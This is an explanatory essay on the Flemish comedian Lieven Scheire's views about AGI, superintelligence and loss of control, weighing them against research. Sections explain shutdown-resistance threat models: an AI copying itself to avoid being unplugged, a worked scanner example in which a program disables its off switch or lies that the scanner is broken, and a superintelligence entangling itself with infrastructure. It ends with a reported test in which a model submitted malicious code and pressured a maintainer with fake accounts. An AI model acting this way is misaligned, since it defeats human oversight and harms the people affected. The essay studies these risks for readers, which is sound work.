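# Lieven Scheire on AI existential risk and superintelligence

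## Who is Lieven Scheire, and where has he spoken about AI?

Lieven Scheire (born 3 May 1981) is a Flemish comedian, television presenter and science communicator. Since 2023 he has explained artificial intelligence (AI) to general audiences, mostly through a theatre show, *Artificiële Intelligentie (A.I.)*, which he has also turned into a book and performed in English. The publisher of his book *AI* (2024) says the show sold more than 160,000 tickets in its first year. Scheire has also commented, usually briefly, on whether AI could match or surpass human intelligence and whether anyone should fear it.

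### From sketch comedy to science

Scheire comes from Wachtebeke, in East Flanders. He studied physics at Ghent University but left in his last year to go on stage, according to *Lieven Scheire*, Tessl's speaker page for a 2026 software conference. He won a stand-up award in 2002. He and his cousin Jonas Geirnaert founded Neveneffecten ("side effects"), a cabaret group that Koen De Poorter and Jelle De Beule later joined. The group won the jury prize at a student cabaret festival in Groningen in 2003. From 2005 it wrote and performed *Neveneffecten*, a series of absurd mock documentaries in the style of National Geographic, for Flemish public television.

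Scheire later brought science into his work. He presented *Scheire en de schepping* (2012), *Team Scheire* (2018) and *Ons DNA* (2022) on television, and toured theatres with shows on special relativity and human genetics. He took the relativity show to the Edinburgh Fringe in 2015, where every performance sold out, according to *Lieven GOES UK*, his website for British audiences. He has also been a guest on *No Such Thing as a Fish*, the podcast of the researchers behind the BBC quiz show *QI*.

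He is also the founder and public face of Nerdland, a science brand whose Dutch-language podcast he hosts with colleagues including the former cancer researcher Hetty Helsmoortel and the computer scientist Jeroen Baert. Tessl says the podcast has over 300,000 monthly listeners and the yearly Nerdland Festival draws more than 25,000 visitors. These are publicity figures, but the festival figure is roughly consistent with the more than 20,000 visitors his own site reports for 2023.

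Scheire studied physics, which is a more exact description than "physicist", the word used in his publicity. At the 2026 conference he said himself that he had studied physics, and joked that he felt entitled to talk about AI now that it was winning Nobel Prizes in the subject. (John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 physics prize for work on neural networks, which are software made of many connected units that adjusts the strength of its connections by training on examples.) None of his biographies mentions any research in AI. He reads about the field and explains it as a comedian, and he told the British listings magazine What's On that stand-up makes you "aim for the joke when you can". His claims about where AI is heading deserve roughly the trust one would give a good science journalist, and the technical support for them has to come from the people he relies on.

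### The AI show

The show predates most of the public debate about AI risk. By 30 January 2023, an organiser on Nieuwe Mensen Leren Kennen, a Dutch site for meeting new people, was collecting money for a group outing to see it in Eindhoven on 11 April, because tickets had nearly sold out (*Uitverkocht Artificiele Intelligentie met Lieven Scheire*). ChatGPT, which brought large language models (neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text) to a mass public, was then two months old.

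Scheire then moved to bigger halls. Capitole Gent's *Lieven Scheire* lists eighteen dates in Ghent, Antwerp and the Trixxo Theater between November 2023 and November 2024. The Belgian and Dutch run ended on 26 December 2024 in Antwerp's Lotto Arena, which Beat Tickets' *Lieven Scheire* billed as the largest venue he had ever played.

By then he was already performing it in English. He gave a version as a keynote in 2023 at Love Tomorrow Campus, an offshoot of the Tomorrowland dance festival, and later took it to science festivals in Northern Ireland and Norwich. Beyond the Joke's *UK Dates For Comedian, Physics Nerd and Science Commentator Lieven Scheire* announced a sixteen-date UK theatre tour for March 2026, from Leeds on the 11th to Doncaster on the 31st.

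The script changed over those three years. Scheire told What's On that he adapts it when needed, because every few months some breakthrough "changes the conversation". So a report of a 2024 performance is poor evidence of what he said in 2026. His next show, *Robots*, is about humanoid machines and opens in Ghent on 21 January 2027, according to Beat Tickets.

### The worry he gets asked about

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Scheire similarly defines it as a system that "can do everything". *Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system.

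Loss of control over an AI and permanent damage can each occur without the other. People could lose control of a fairly limited system, such as a program that trades shares, and suffer only a day of market losses, while a government could do permanent damage with an AI that it fully controls. Of the four terms, Scheire uses only AGI in his two fullest statements.

The worry is that an AI system could pursue a goal its developers did not intend. They train a modern system instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot be certain what it has learned to aim at. If it can work out that people will switch it off when they notice the unintended goal, it has a reason to prevent that, and if it is much more capable than they are, it may succeed. An interviewee said in the Flemish newspaper Het Nieuwsblad (2024) that pulling the plug might not help, because such a system would not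 sit on one computer and could copy itself to others like a virus.

Most general audiences first heard this in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, left Google that same month so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and the IT magazine *Computable* covered his departure for Dutch-speaking readers. According to DailyAI's *De 'Godfather van AI' vreest dat AI de mensheid kan overnemen* (2023), he told the American programme *60 Minutes* in October that he could not be sure how things would turn out, but that they could go very wrong very fast without precautions.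 The Belgian business paper *De Tijd* ran a piece on 3 June 2023 under a headline that translates as "How dangerous will AI become?", which Tilburg University's *Media contributions* (2023) lists because a Tilburg researcher spoke to the paper.

Some researchers disliked the direction of the debate. Roel Dobbe told Computable that he found Hinton hypocritical. Google had dismissed the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru after she and her colleagues raised concerns about large AI models, and Hinton, who still worked there, had not defended her. He had since told CNN that her concerns were less existential than his.

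Scheire was selling tickets before any of this happened, so he cannot have written the first version of the show in response. But from spring 2023 on, many people in his audience would have seen the headlines.

### What there is to go on

Most of what Scheire has said about AGI and danger, at least in readable form, comes from one interview and one keynote.

The What's On interview, which promoted the UK tour, is undated, but the best guess is early 2026. Scheire mentions GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and the article ends with an announcement of shows from 12 March 2026. He also recalls that his AI talk was the opening act for Barack Obama "two years ago". Obama opened the SuperNova technology festival on 17 March 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *'Europe has too many rules' former president Obama tells awe-struck festival-goers* (2024). Belga News Agency's *Obama in Belgium*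 put the audience at around 2,000.

This interview is the better of the two texts on the danger of AI, because the interviewer raised the fear of it and asked a follow-up. But the answers are short and polished, and a reader can't tell how much an editor trimmed them. The piece was meant to sell theatre tickets, so it is unsurprising that nobody asked him what was wrong with a researcher's argument. The magazine ran the same text in another regional edition of What's On, so the two copies count as one statement.

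Scheire had a thirty-minute keynote slot at 1:55 p.m. on 1 June 2026 at AI Native DevCon, a London conference for software developers. The software company Tessl published the transcript in *AI Native DevCon 2026 London* (2026). Early in the talk, Scheire says that AI will turn seventy "in two weeks", on 18 June, which is consistent with the 1 June date.

The transcript of this talk was produced by a speech-to-text program. It has no speaker labels and is full of mistakes. For example, "Dutch" became "dodge", and a robot that plays *Where's Wally?* became "wearer's only robot". Most of the mistakes are harmless, but one affects his statement about AGI, which reads "I am not sure that AGI will lead to AGI". Tessl takes the first "AGI" to be a mishearing of "AI", and the word "suffering" a few words later to be probably "reasoning". Both corrections are sensible, but they make any quotation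 of Scheire on AGI from this talk a reconstruction.

Scheire normally speaks to laypeople, and he told the developers that he felt "pretty peer reviewed" in front of them. He skipped explanations he would usually give and spent most of the half hour on pattern recognition. He described how a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and why another that seemed to tell wolves from huskies was really detecting snow in the background. He also described a camera system at a Scottish football ground that kept following the assistant referee's bald head instead of the ball. Then he said he was running out of time and wrapped up. He had twice put off discussing how far these systems can think until the party that evening.

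The English-language show ran for an hour at Norwich Theatre's *Lieven Scheire* event, so the developers heard perhaps half of it. He did not mention superintelligence or human extinction to them, but the talk was short and the audience was developers, so this is very weak evidence of what he thinks about either.

The full show would be more useful than both texts together, but no transcript or viewable recording of it has turned up. A recording may well exist, since a film-database entry, *Lieven Scheire* (2025), lists a Dutch-language *Lieven Scheire: AI* with a release date of 10 January 2025, about two weeks after the Lotto Arena finale.

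The remaining sources are accounts by people who attended the show. The fullest is *Lieven Scheire review* by Gilroy, a physics student writing for the Bristol student newspaper *Epigram*, who reports the show's main explanations and its closing advice about worrying over the right things. He mentions a Sunday evening, which matches the Bristol date of 15 March 2026. Edwards (2026), in *Lieven Scheire*, saw the Worcester performance three days earlier and found it reassuring. The Flemish engineers' association ie-net reported on the Dutch-language version in *Theatershow Lieven Scheire op zaterdag 2 Maart 2024 in het Theatrium Mechelen* (2024). Its members mainly remembered an AI-generated picture of a platypus on a horse in Mechelen's market square and a break-up letter that also involved platypuses.

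AI wrote some of the text in these sources, so that text can't serve as evidence. An AI system wrote the second half of the ie-net report after a member asked it to write up the evening. ChatGPT wrote all the reviews of the show in Concertnews' *A.I. about A.I. by Lieven Scheire* (2023), including one that praises its "robotic performers". Concertnews openly states this.

The web page for Lieven Scheire's show *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.)* is undated advertising. Its core sentences had already appeared in Dutch in January 2023, in the listing for the Eindhoven performance, and Tessl printed them again in the programme for June 2026. The page therefore cannot establish what Scheire thought in any particular year or whether he changed his mind.

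The book is easier to date, since the English edition came out on 10 July 2024. It has 178 pages, and there is also a Dutch edition. It has the advantage of being his own prose rather than a reporter's account or an automatic transcript. But the publisher presents it as a gentle introduction to how neural networks work, and a book from mid-2024 can't show what he thought two years later.

The podcast may well contain more of Scheire's talk about AI than all other sources combined, but it is the hardest source to use because the episodes are in Dutch and no readable transcripts have turned up. Microsoft's *The Nerdland AI Assistant* (2024) describes how Microsoft employees transcribed the episodes by machine to build a search assistant for listeners, but that assistant's answers are a language model's paraphrases and can't stand in for Scheire's words. Remarks on the podcast also have to be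 matched to the right speaker. Baert tours with his own AI show, and the blurb on Jeroen Baert's website jokes about superintelligence taking over one day, if it ever does, which it calls "a BIG if". A similar line from a podcast episode would count as Scheire's only if the voice were clearly his.

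## Does he expect AI to reach general intelligence or superintelligence?

Scheire doubts that today's kind of AI will lead to AGI, but he hasn't ruled it out. The reasons he gave in the June 2026 keynote concern how language models work more than what they can do. The sources found contain no statement from him about superintelligence.

### From pattern recognition to a question mark

Scheire likes to define AI in one sentence as "a new kind of software that is good at pattern recognition". He told the developers that he uses this definition to give people a more realistic view of AI, because neural networks produce such impressive results that people start to see "magical machines" that think and reason like a human being. He is "still convinced that they are not", according to Tessl's transcript.

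His argument starts with the limits of older software. Anyone can write down the steps for a program that asks five people their age and prints the average, but nobody can do so for one that tells cats from dogs in photographs. Both animals come in all colours, and a rule that finds eyes by looking for two dark spots soon fails. A neural network needs no such rule, because it learns from labelled pictures until it gives the right answer for pictures it has never seen.

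Scheire says AI took off only recently because developers had long lacked computing power and data. Luc Steels, a pioneer of Belgian AI research, gave much the same explanation to VUB, the Dutch-speaking university in Brussels.

In Scheire's account, networks learned to recognise patterns, then to generate images and video, and then to generate language. Developers fed the generated language back into the system, which produced agentic AI, which can carry out a task over many steps. He is unsure about AGI, the next step "they all dream of". He sees "very impressive language imitation" and doesn't think the architecture supports human-like conceptual thinking.

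The argument also depends on an unstated premise, that a system can't do everything people do unless it has concepts. That premise is plausible. His claim that a system which imitates language has no concepts is more doubtful.

### The story about a cat

Scheire is convinced that a language model asked for a story about a cat has no conceptual idea of what a cat is, and that the word "cat" is just a data point that statistically follows the ones before it. Gilroy, reviewing the Bristol show, compares this to the three suggestions above a phone's keyboard. A chatbot also guesses the next word, but in text it is writing itself. Gilroy adds, in his own words rather than Scheire's, that ChatGPT "has no idea" what its words mean.

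If a story contains the words "Anna opened the door and in walked her", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The numbers below are invented.

| Next word | With no earlier sentence | After a sentence about a saucer of milk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| brother | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| anything else | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The program draws one word according to these odds, adds it to the text and calculates a new list for the next word. If "purring" then has a probability of 0.10, the chance of getting "cat purring" after the milk sentence is 0.80 × 0.10, or 0.08. A real model works with fragments of words and a list many thousands of entries long, but the procedure is the same.

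So Scheire describes the output correctly, but the table doesn't show why "cat" went from 0.30 to 0.80. The network might have learned only that "milk" and "cat" often occur close together. Or it might have a representation of cats, connected to milk, fur, claws and doors, that it uses whenever cats matter to the text. Either could produce 0.80, so knowing that the network predicts the next word doesn't tell us whether it has concepts.

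Two other claims in his talk make the conclusion harder to support. He told the developers that pattern recognition is the basic task of any biological brain, and that a neural network mimics the brain's architecture. If so, being a pattern recogniser doesn't by itself rule out conceptual thought, since people are capable of it. He also said that "nobody knows" why a trained network outputs "cat" when given a picture of a cat. If so, it is hard to be sure that the network has no concept of a cat.

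Scheire told What's On that the answers of language models "echo what the average internet user writes". That fits a model after the first stage of training, when it has learned to continue text from the internet, better than it fits a finished chatbot of 2026. In a later stage, developers now also reward the model for things like correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming, which changes how likely it is to produce particular words.

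### Where he is less sure

Scheire undercut his own argument a little at the end of the keynote. He said you can ask a language model for a poem (the transcript has "summit", which Tessl reads as "sonnet") about an animal and a certain emotion, and the result "absolutely blows my mind". He concluded that there is "a lot of room for debate" about how much conceptual thinking neural networks do.

He was even more balanced in his What's On interview before his UK tour, saying that many researchers believe AGI is getting closer while others dismiss it as a pipe dream. He didn't say who he thinks is right. He said that if more efficient methods free up computing power, it will "almost certainly" go into the race towards AGI. This is a prediction about what companies will do, and it doesn't imply that he expects any of them to reach AGI.

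The student journalist Narkunaite (2026) reports a firmer answer in *An Interview with Lieven Scheire*. She asked him in February whether AI could take over the world, and he replied that it is "very far" from overtaking purely human tasks. She quotes only the words "very far" and doesn't say which tasks he meant, so this is weak evidence of what he expects. But it suggests that he thought of human-level AI as distant a few months before the keynote.

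Scheire's uncertainty was a respectable position in the spring of 2026, and experts in Belgium and the Netherlands disagree in much the way he describes. Vincent Ginis, a professor in Brussels, told VUB that AI is evolving "blindly" towards AGI. The Amsterdam computer scientist Pemberton (2026), in *There's No I in AI*, takes a sceptical view close to Scheire's. The BBC radio programme *Are Large Language Models a Dead End?* (2026) reported that leading researchers were setting up their own laboratories because they doubted that language models could ever understand the world.

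### Consciousness, concepts and AGI

Scheire is "not sure" about AGI. He is more confident about what language models lack, saying flatly that they have no consciousness and that he is "convinced" they have no concept of a cat.

A system is conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that system. A concept here is something inside the system that represents a kind of thing and that the system can use in new situations. AGI is defined by how well a system performs, regardless of what happens inside it.

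Even if Scheire is right that language models experience nothing, that doesn't show that they lack ability or an internal representation of cats. A chess program presumably experiences nothing, and it still beats every human player. Nor does consciousness imply general intelligence, since a real cat is very probably conscious but isn't generally intelligent. In Vox's *When it comes to AI, we are a bit like children*, the AI professor Pim Haselager distinguishes these properties, listing "genuine understanding, sentience, and general intelligence" as three ingredients, none of which he expects any time soon.

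A lack of concepts would be a much better reason to doubt AGI than a lack of consciousness, because many tasks seem to require applying an idea from one setting in another. The cat story is therefore more relevant to the question than anything he says about consciousness.

Scheire's claim that the models have no consciousness is also stronger than his reasons for it. Right after making it, he told What's On that we don't know what causes consciousness in humans and aren't sure whether this technology could ever have it. Those premises support uncertainty more than denial, and uncertainty is where the philosopher Tom McClelland starts in the University of Cambridge's *Speaker Spotlight*. Scheire may have said more in Global's *#62 The Somethingist*, a podcast episode with him about consciousness and AI minds, but only its description is available in writing.

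### What researchers have found inside the models

Whether language models have concepts is partly an empirical question, and researchers have had better tools for answering it since 2025. The study most directly relevant to Scheire's view is about poems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the network from millions of "features", each of which tends to become active for something a person can recognise, such as a particular word or the idea of smallness. They traced which features influenced which others, then checked the result by suppressing or adding features in the real model.

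The researchers, who had expected to find no planning, gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it write a second line to rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before it wrote any of the second line, and it then steered the line towards "rabbit". A model that looked only one word ahead would start the line without having chosen a rhyme and might not find one at the end. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme.

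Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the cat example. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active in all three languages, while other features handled the choice of language. A model that only recorded which English words follow which others wouldn't produce that result.

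The study has limits. The researchers say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The stand-in copies the real network imperfectly, the prompts were short, and Anthropic was studying its own product. A feature for "rabbit" captures much less than a child knows about rabbits. By December 2026, the method still did not provide a full explanation of a model. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult, although translating its internal activity into text was proving tractable.

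There is evidence on Scheire's side too. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them well. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravity. Instead, its answers implied a nonsensical law, which changed depending on the sample of data they used. So a network can predict well without having the concept a physicist would use. But this network was small and was trained only on orbital data, so the result is only weak evidence about large chatbots.

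These results suggest that the strong version of Scheire's claim, that the word "cat" is only a statistical data point to the model, is wrong. Language models have internal representations that work like concepts in at least some cases, and they sometimes plan ahead. It is still unclear how deep or reliable those concepts are, so "a lot of room for debate" describes the question better than "I'm convinced". Ginis had already rejected a cruder form of the idea, that generative AI only spits out a blurry copy of its training data, in *Misvattingen over artificiële intelligentie* (2024), a piece by the Flemish sceptics' society SKEPP.

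### GPT-5 and what came after

Scheire told What's On that the newest language models, "like GPT-5", weren't much better than the previous ones. He asked whether rapid progress was over or AGI was near, and answered "We'll see."

Many people had the same impression of GPT-5 at the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. In August 2025 it estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours, compared with roughly an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. That is a solid gain, but somebody chatting with both models could easily miss it.

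Progress then sped up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Rapid progress was not over, though Scheire had only asked whether it was and had not predicted it.

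The results in mathematics are more awkward for him because they bear on the language-imitation argument. In his keynote he showed Photomath, an app that solves an equation from a photograph, and explained that AI only recognises the formula while ordinary software does the maths. That is true of the app, but by then language models were doing mathematics themselves. In the month before the keynote, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points in a plane, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in the theory of computation since the late 1970s, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). *Quantifying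 the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by a LessWrong author writing as djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

No one had written these proofs before, so the models can't have copied them. One could still call the process imitation of language, since a proof is text and the model produces it piece by piece, but the word would then no longer imply any limit on what such a system can do. Scheire's point about imitation counts against AGI only if it implies such a limit.

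None of this amounts to AGI by Scheire's definition, a system that "can do everything". METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and other people or a computer can check a proof, but the work in many human jobs can't be checked that way. In *Will AI solve biology?*, the neuroscientist Brette calls it a fallacy to infer from AI's progress that it will soon exceed human intelligence everywhere. He is right that the trend alone doesn't prove this. Still, Scheire's doubt rested on a limit in the architecture, and the systems of late 2026 can do far more than one would have expected from language imitation.

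### The word "superintelligence"

The word "superintelligence" doesn't appear in his two fullest statements, in the Exeter interview, or in the published descriptions of his show and book. The closest he comes is the machine that can "think and reason like a human being", which describes matching people rather than surpassing them.

He knows that software can surpass people at a single task. Gilroy learned from the show that an AI system mastered chess in under four hours by playing against itself. Mathematics may be a more important case. In December 2025 the Dutch science journalist Mols reported a theoretical computer scientist's view that it would probably be the first field to show evidence of AI superintelligence. A person could accept all that and still doubt AGI, because a system can be far better than humans in one field and useless in others. In the sources found, no interviewer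 asked Scheire whether he thinks AI could one day be far better than us at nearly everything.

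## Does he think AI could escape human control?

Scheire rejects the idea of a machine that wants to rule over people. But he hasn't said that AI is safe or that a catastrophe is impossible. In the sources found, nobody asked him whether people could lose control of an AI that doesn't want to rule over them.

### The Terminator and the switched-off PC

His fullest statement is one answer in the What's On interview from early 2026. The interviewer had asked an AI system whether we should fear AI and said the reply "quickly turned very dark". Scheire said that language models echo the internet and that people "completely misjudge the real risks of AI". The interviewer asked in what way.

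Scheire said we're "fixated on the Terminator idea", the killer robot of the films, and feel reassured as long as we don't see glowing red eyes. Meanwhile, developers are already training AI systems to play the stock market, and companies are selling military drones with facial recognition. He said the real danger probably lies "in corners we can't see yet". AI isn't "a conscious, evil mastermind", he said, because the drive to dominate is human and part of our evolution. Software lacks that instinct: "Your PC is not angry when you turn it off."

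The argument about motives is that software won't seek control because the drive to dominate comes from evolution, and software didn't evolve. This assumes that only things with a drive to dominate seek control. Scheire doesn't state that assumption, and it is the weakest step in the argument.

The step about evolution also has a smaller problem. Language models learn from text by people who do have the drive to dominate, and Scheire had just said that the models echo what those people write. A chatbot that echoes a threat only produces text, but an AI agent acts on the text it produces, so imitating a human drive might do some of the same damage as having it.

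Scheire thinks the image of the Terminator leaves people too calm, because the AI systems around them look nothing like a killer robot. His remark resembles the common complaint that talk of doomsday distracts from the harm AI does now, but his point is nearly the opposite. The Flemish journalist Walraven (2026) makes that complaint in *Doemdenkbeelden domineren niet zomaar AI-debat*. He also writes that AI scientists see no need to fear a superintelligence that escapes human control, though some, including Hinton, do fear it.

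There is little evidence for the distraction complaint anyway. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by philosophers in Belgium, concludes that attention to present harms held steady or grew while talk of extinction spread. In September 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. The paper's evidence ends in 2024, though, and Walraven is writing about the White House agreements of autumn 2026.

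### Markets, drones and the black swan

Scheire doesn't explain how trading systems or drones would cause a disaster, but some ways are easy to guess. Trading programs act too fast for anyone to supervise, and they react to each other. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, ordinary trading software helped push American share prices down steeply, though they recovered most of the loss within the hour. A drone with facial recognition can mistake one face for another and kill the wrong person. It can also kill the person its owner chose, but then the danger comes from the owner, who still controls the machine.

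The drones deserve more attention. The Belgian philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh, a professor in Vienna, joined the United Nations' scientific panel on AI in February 2026. He told the magazine Knack that the panel's mandate excludes military uses, and that he had criticised this internally (Hulstaert, 2026, *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*).

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two ways AI could lead to human extinction. People could cause accidents with AI or misuse it, or an AI system could pursue its own goals against human interests. Scheire's examples all involve accidents or misuse, although he doesn't say any of them could end humanity. Dangers of this kind may be just as serious as the other kind. The paper cites a study in which an AI system built to find medicines was easily repurposed to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons.

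A *black swan* is a rare event with large consequences that almost nobody expected. Scheire asks where the one "we don't see coming" is, and imagines a "seemingly trivial glitch" with massive consequences. He probably doesn't think catastrophe is impossible, then, but he doesn't say how massive he means. We also can't tell from the remark what he thinks about losing control to a superintelligence, because that danger has been in the headlines since 2023 and so can't be the one nobody sees coming.

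On the undated links page of his website, Lieven Scheire gives a more practical warning about OpenClaw, an AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can access their email, calendar and many other programs. Under the words "here be dragons", he warns that it has many security vulnerabilities and that people should use it "with extreme care" and only if they know what they're doing. He lists two other agents, a web browser and an email sorter, without any warning. Security flaws like OpenClaw's can let an intruder take over the agent, so the owner can lose control of it to another person even if the AI has no goal of its own.

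### Wolves, snow and rulers

In the June 2026 keynote, Scheire explained why a flaw in an AI system can stay hidden. According to Tessl's transcript, he said developers of a neural network tell the computer to "go figure it out yourself" and get a "black box" that works, although nobody knows how. He compared it to Belgian politics, which he said somehow works as long as you don't touch it.

His main example was a network that classified pictures of wolves and huskies. In his version, its developers trained it on many pictures, and it got every new one right until it labelled a wolf as a husky with complete certainty. They then wrote software that changed one small area of the picture at a time to see which changes affected the answer. The resulting heat map showed that the network relied only on whether there was snow in the background.

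The original experiment was staged. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the researchers chose twenty training pictures by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to find out whether people would notice. The classifier was a simple statistical model that used features from one of Google's existing neural networks, not a whole network trained on wolves and huskies.

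The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. The researchers then showed them which parts of the pictures had driven the answers. After that, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned the snow.

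Scheire describes the method of detection fairly well, but he presents a deliberate trap as an accident. The experiment is good evidence that trained people can miss such a flaw and that an explanation helps them find it, but it doesn't show how often networks pick up such flaws by themselves. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, a medical review from 2019, also calls the story a "classic example" without mentioning that the researchers had planned the result.

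His other example holds up better. He told the developers about "an app, I think" that checked photographs of skin spots for cancer. Its makers had collected photographs of harmless spots from volunteers and of confirmed cancers from doctors. The first version went wrong because it relied mainly on whether there was a doctor's ruler next to the spot.

The dermatologist Roberto Novoa gave a less dramatic account to The Daily Beast. He and his colleagues at Stanford had trained an algorithm on about 129,000 images, and it did as well as board-certified dermatologists in a test. Dermatologists tend to get out a ruler only when a spot worries them, so the algorithm was more likely to classify a spot as malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. This bias was real and unintended, but Novoa didn't say that the algorithm relied mainly on the ruler. The smartphone app was still only a plan.

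The problem extends beyond Stanford's data. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions, describes stray objects in the images as a "documented, general problem". It cites researchers who removed the skin spot from the pictures and found that their classifiers stayed accurate, apparently by relying on the rulers, ink marks, hair and frame borders that remained. The medical review mentions another system that had learned to associate pneumonia with portable X-ray machines. Either case would be a better example than the huskies.

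Scheire doesn't connect these stories with the black swan, which he brought up months earlier in a different setting. They do fit it, because a ruler in a photograph is a very trivial glitch. But a biased skin test is far from a catastrophe. For a catastrophe to happen, a great many people would have to rely on the same flawed system, or give it control of something much more dangerous than a diagnosis.

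Scheire's description of AI as a black box also has a consequence for loss of control that he doesn't draw. The snow classifier learned a rule that fit its training pictures but wasn't the one a user would have wanted, and nobody could tell from its correct answers. An AI system could learn the wrong goal in the same way. This supports the first half of the worry about AI takeover, that developers can't be sure what goal they have trained a system to pursue.

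### Why software might resist without anger

The strongest objection to the switched-off PC argument is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that capable systems with very different goals have the same reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Swoboda and colleagues, who take the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others, distinguish a final goal, which a system pursues for its own sake, from an instrumental goal, which it pursues because it helps with the final one. Staying switched on, gathering resources, becoming more capable and keeping the goal itself unchanged are useful for almost any final goal.

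Suppose a library has a program that scans 100 pages an hour, and its only goal is to scan as many pages as possible in a ten-hour shift. There is a 50% chance that a librarian will need the scanner after two hours and switch the program off. The program can leave the switch alone or spend the first hour disabling it.

| What the program does | Pages if the librarian doesn't need the scanner | Pages if she does | Average |
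| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves the switch alone | 1,000 | 200 | 600 |
| Disables the switch | 900 | 900 | 900 |

A program that picks the higher average disables the switch. If the chance of an interruption is *p*, leaving the switch alone yields 1,000 − 800*p* pages on average, so disabling it yields more whenever *p* is above one in eight. The calculation doesn't include anger, ambition or a wish to live. The result could be the same if the goal were translating letters or watering plants.

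The reason a PC doesn't resist is that it doesn't compare possible actions by their results, not that it lacks anger. Scheire's comparison therefore applies to the PC on his desk but not to a system that plans.

The library could subtract 500 pages from the score for tampering with the switch. Disabling the switch would then score 400 pages, and the program would leave it alone. But the program might get the same benefit by telling the librarian that the scanner was broken, unless somebody had thought to penalise that too.

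### What his side can answer

The scanner program's only goal is one number, and it has an exact model of what the librarian might do. Real AI agents are built differently. Developers train them on many kinds of behaviour at once, including following instructions, and an agent that has learned to stop on request doesn't face the choice in the table. Instrumental convergence describes a tendency in systems that plan well towards a fixed goal, and experiments are needed to find out how closely a given AI system fits that description.

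Coeckelbergh told SKEPP that people made AI and still control it, and that an intelligent system can't simply take over, because intelligence doesn't automatically bring power. His example was the ministers of the Trump administration. In the library, the program can disable the switch only if somebody has given it access. Even a system that plans brilliantly can't do much without access, money or people who will obey it.

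I think this is the best reply available to Scheire, but it depends on what people choose to hand over.

Coeckelbergh told Hulstaert that people increasingly leave decisions to technological systems, which can give AI the kind of authority bureaucracies used to have. OpenClaw's users voluntarily give an agent access to their email, despite the risks. Coeckelbergh also said that people can still change course, because technology is the result of human choices and not a force of nature. He said the greatest risk to democracy is that citizens can no longer be sure what is true.

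Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop a dangerous AI. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if an AI tried to wipe them out. Scheire says only that a PC wouldn't mind being switched off, which doesn't imply that people could always switch it off.

The paper rejects Schmidt's argument for a superintelligence that already exists. Such a system could foresee the attempt, copy itself to other places, break into networks, or become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would do great damage. The authors find it more promising to stop before anybody builds one, but people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for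 in 2023. (Uuk, one of the authors, works for that institute.)

Their case against the off switch depends heavily on the definition of superintelligence. If a system is far better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning, it can probably get power that nobody gave it. Coeckelbergh's point is more convincing for weaker systems. Scheire may have only those in mind, since he doubts that today's AI will even reach AGI.

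The paper also considers the view that the real danger is human weakness. This is close to Scheire's remark that the drive to dominate is human, and to the Yuval Harari line he quotes on stage. The paper accepts that better human behaviour would prevent many serious risks. But if every careless decision by a developer counts as human weakness, so does almost every accident with any technology, and the argument is no longer a reason to ignore AI takeover. Preventing that carelessness might require studying AI takeover itself.

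### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The model submitted malicious code and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

It happened in a test, which is weak evidence of how often the model would do the same in ordinary use.

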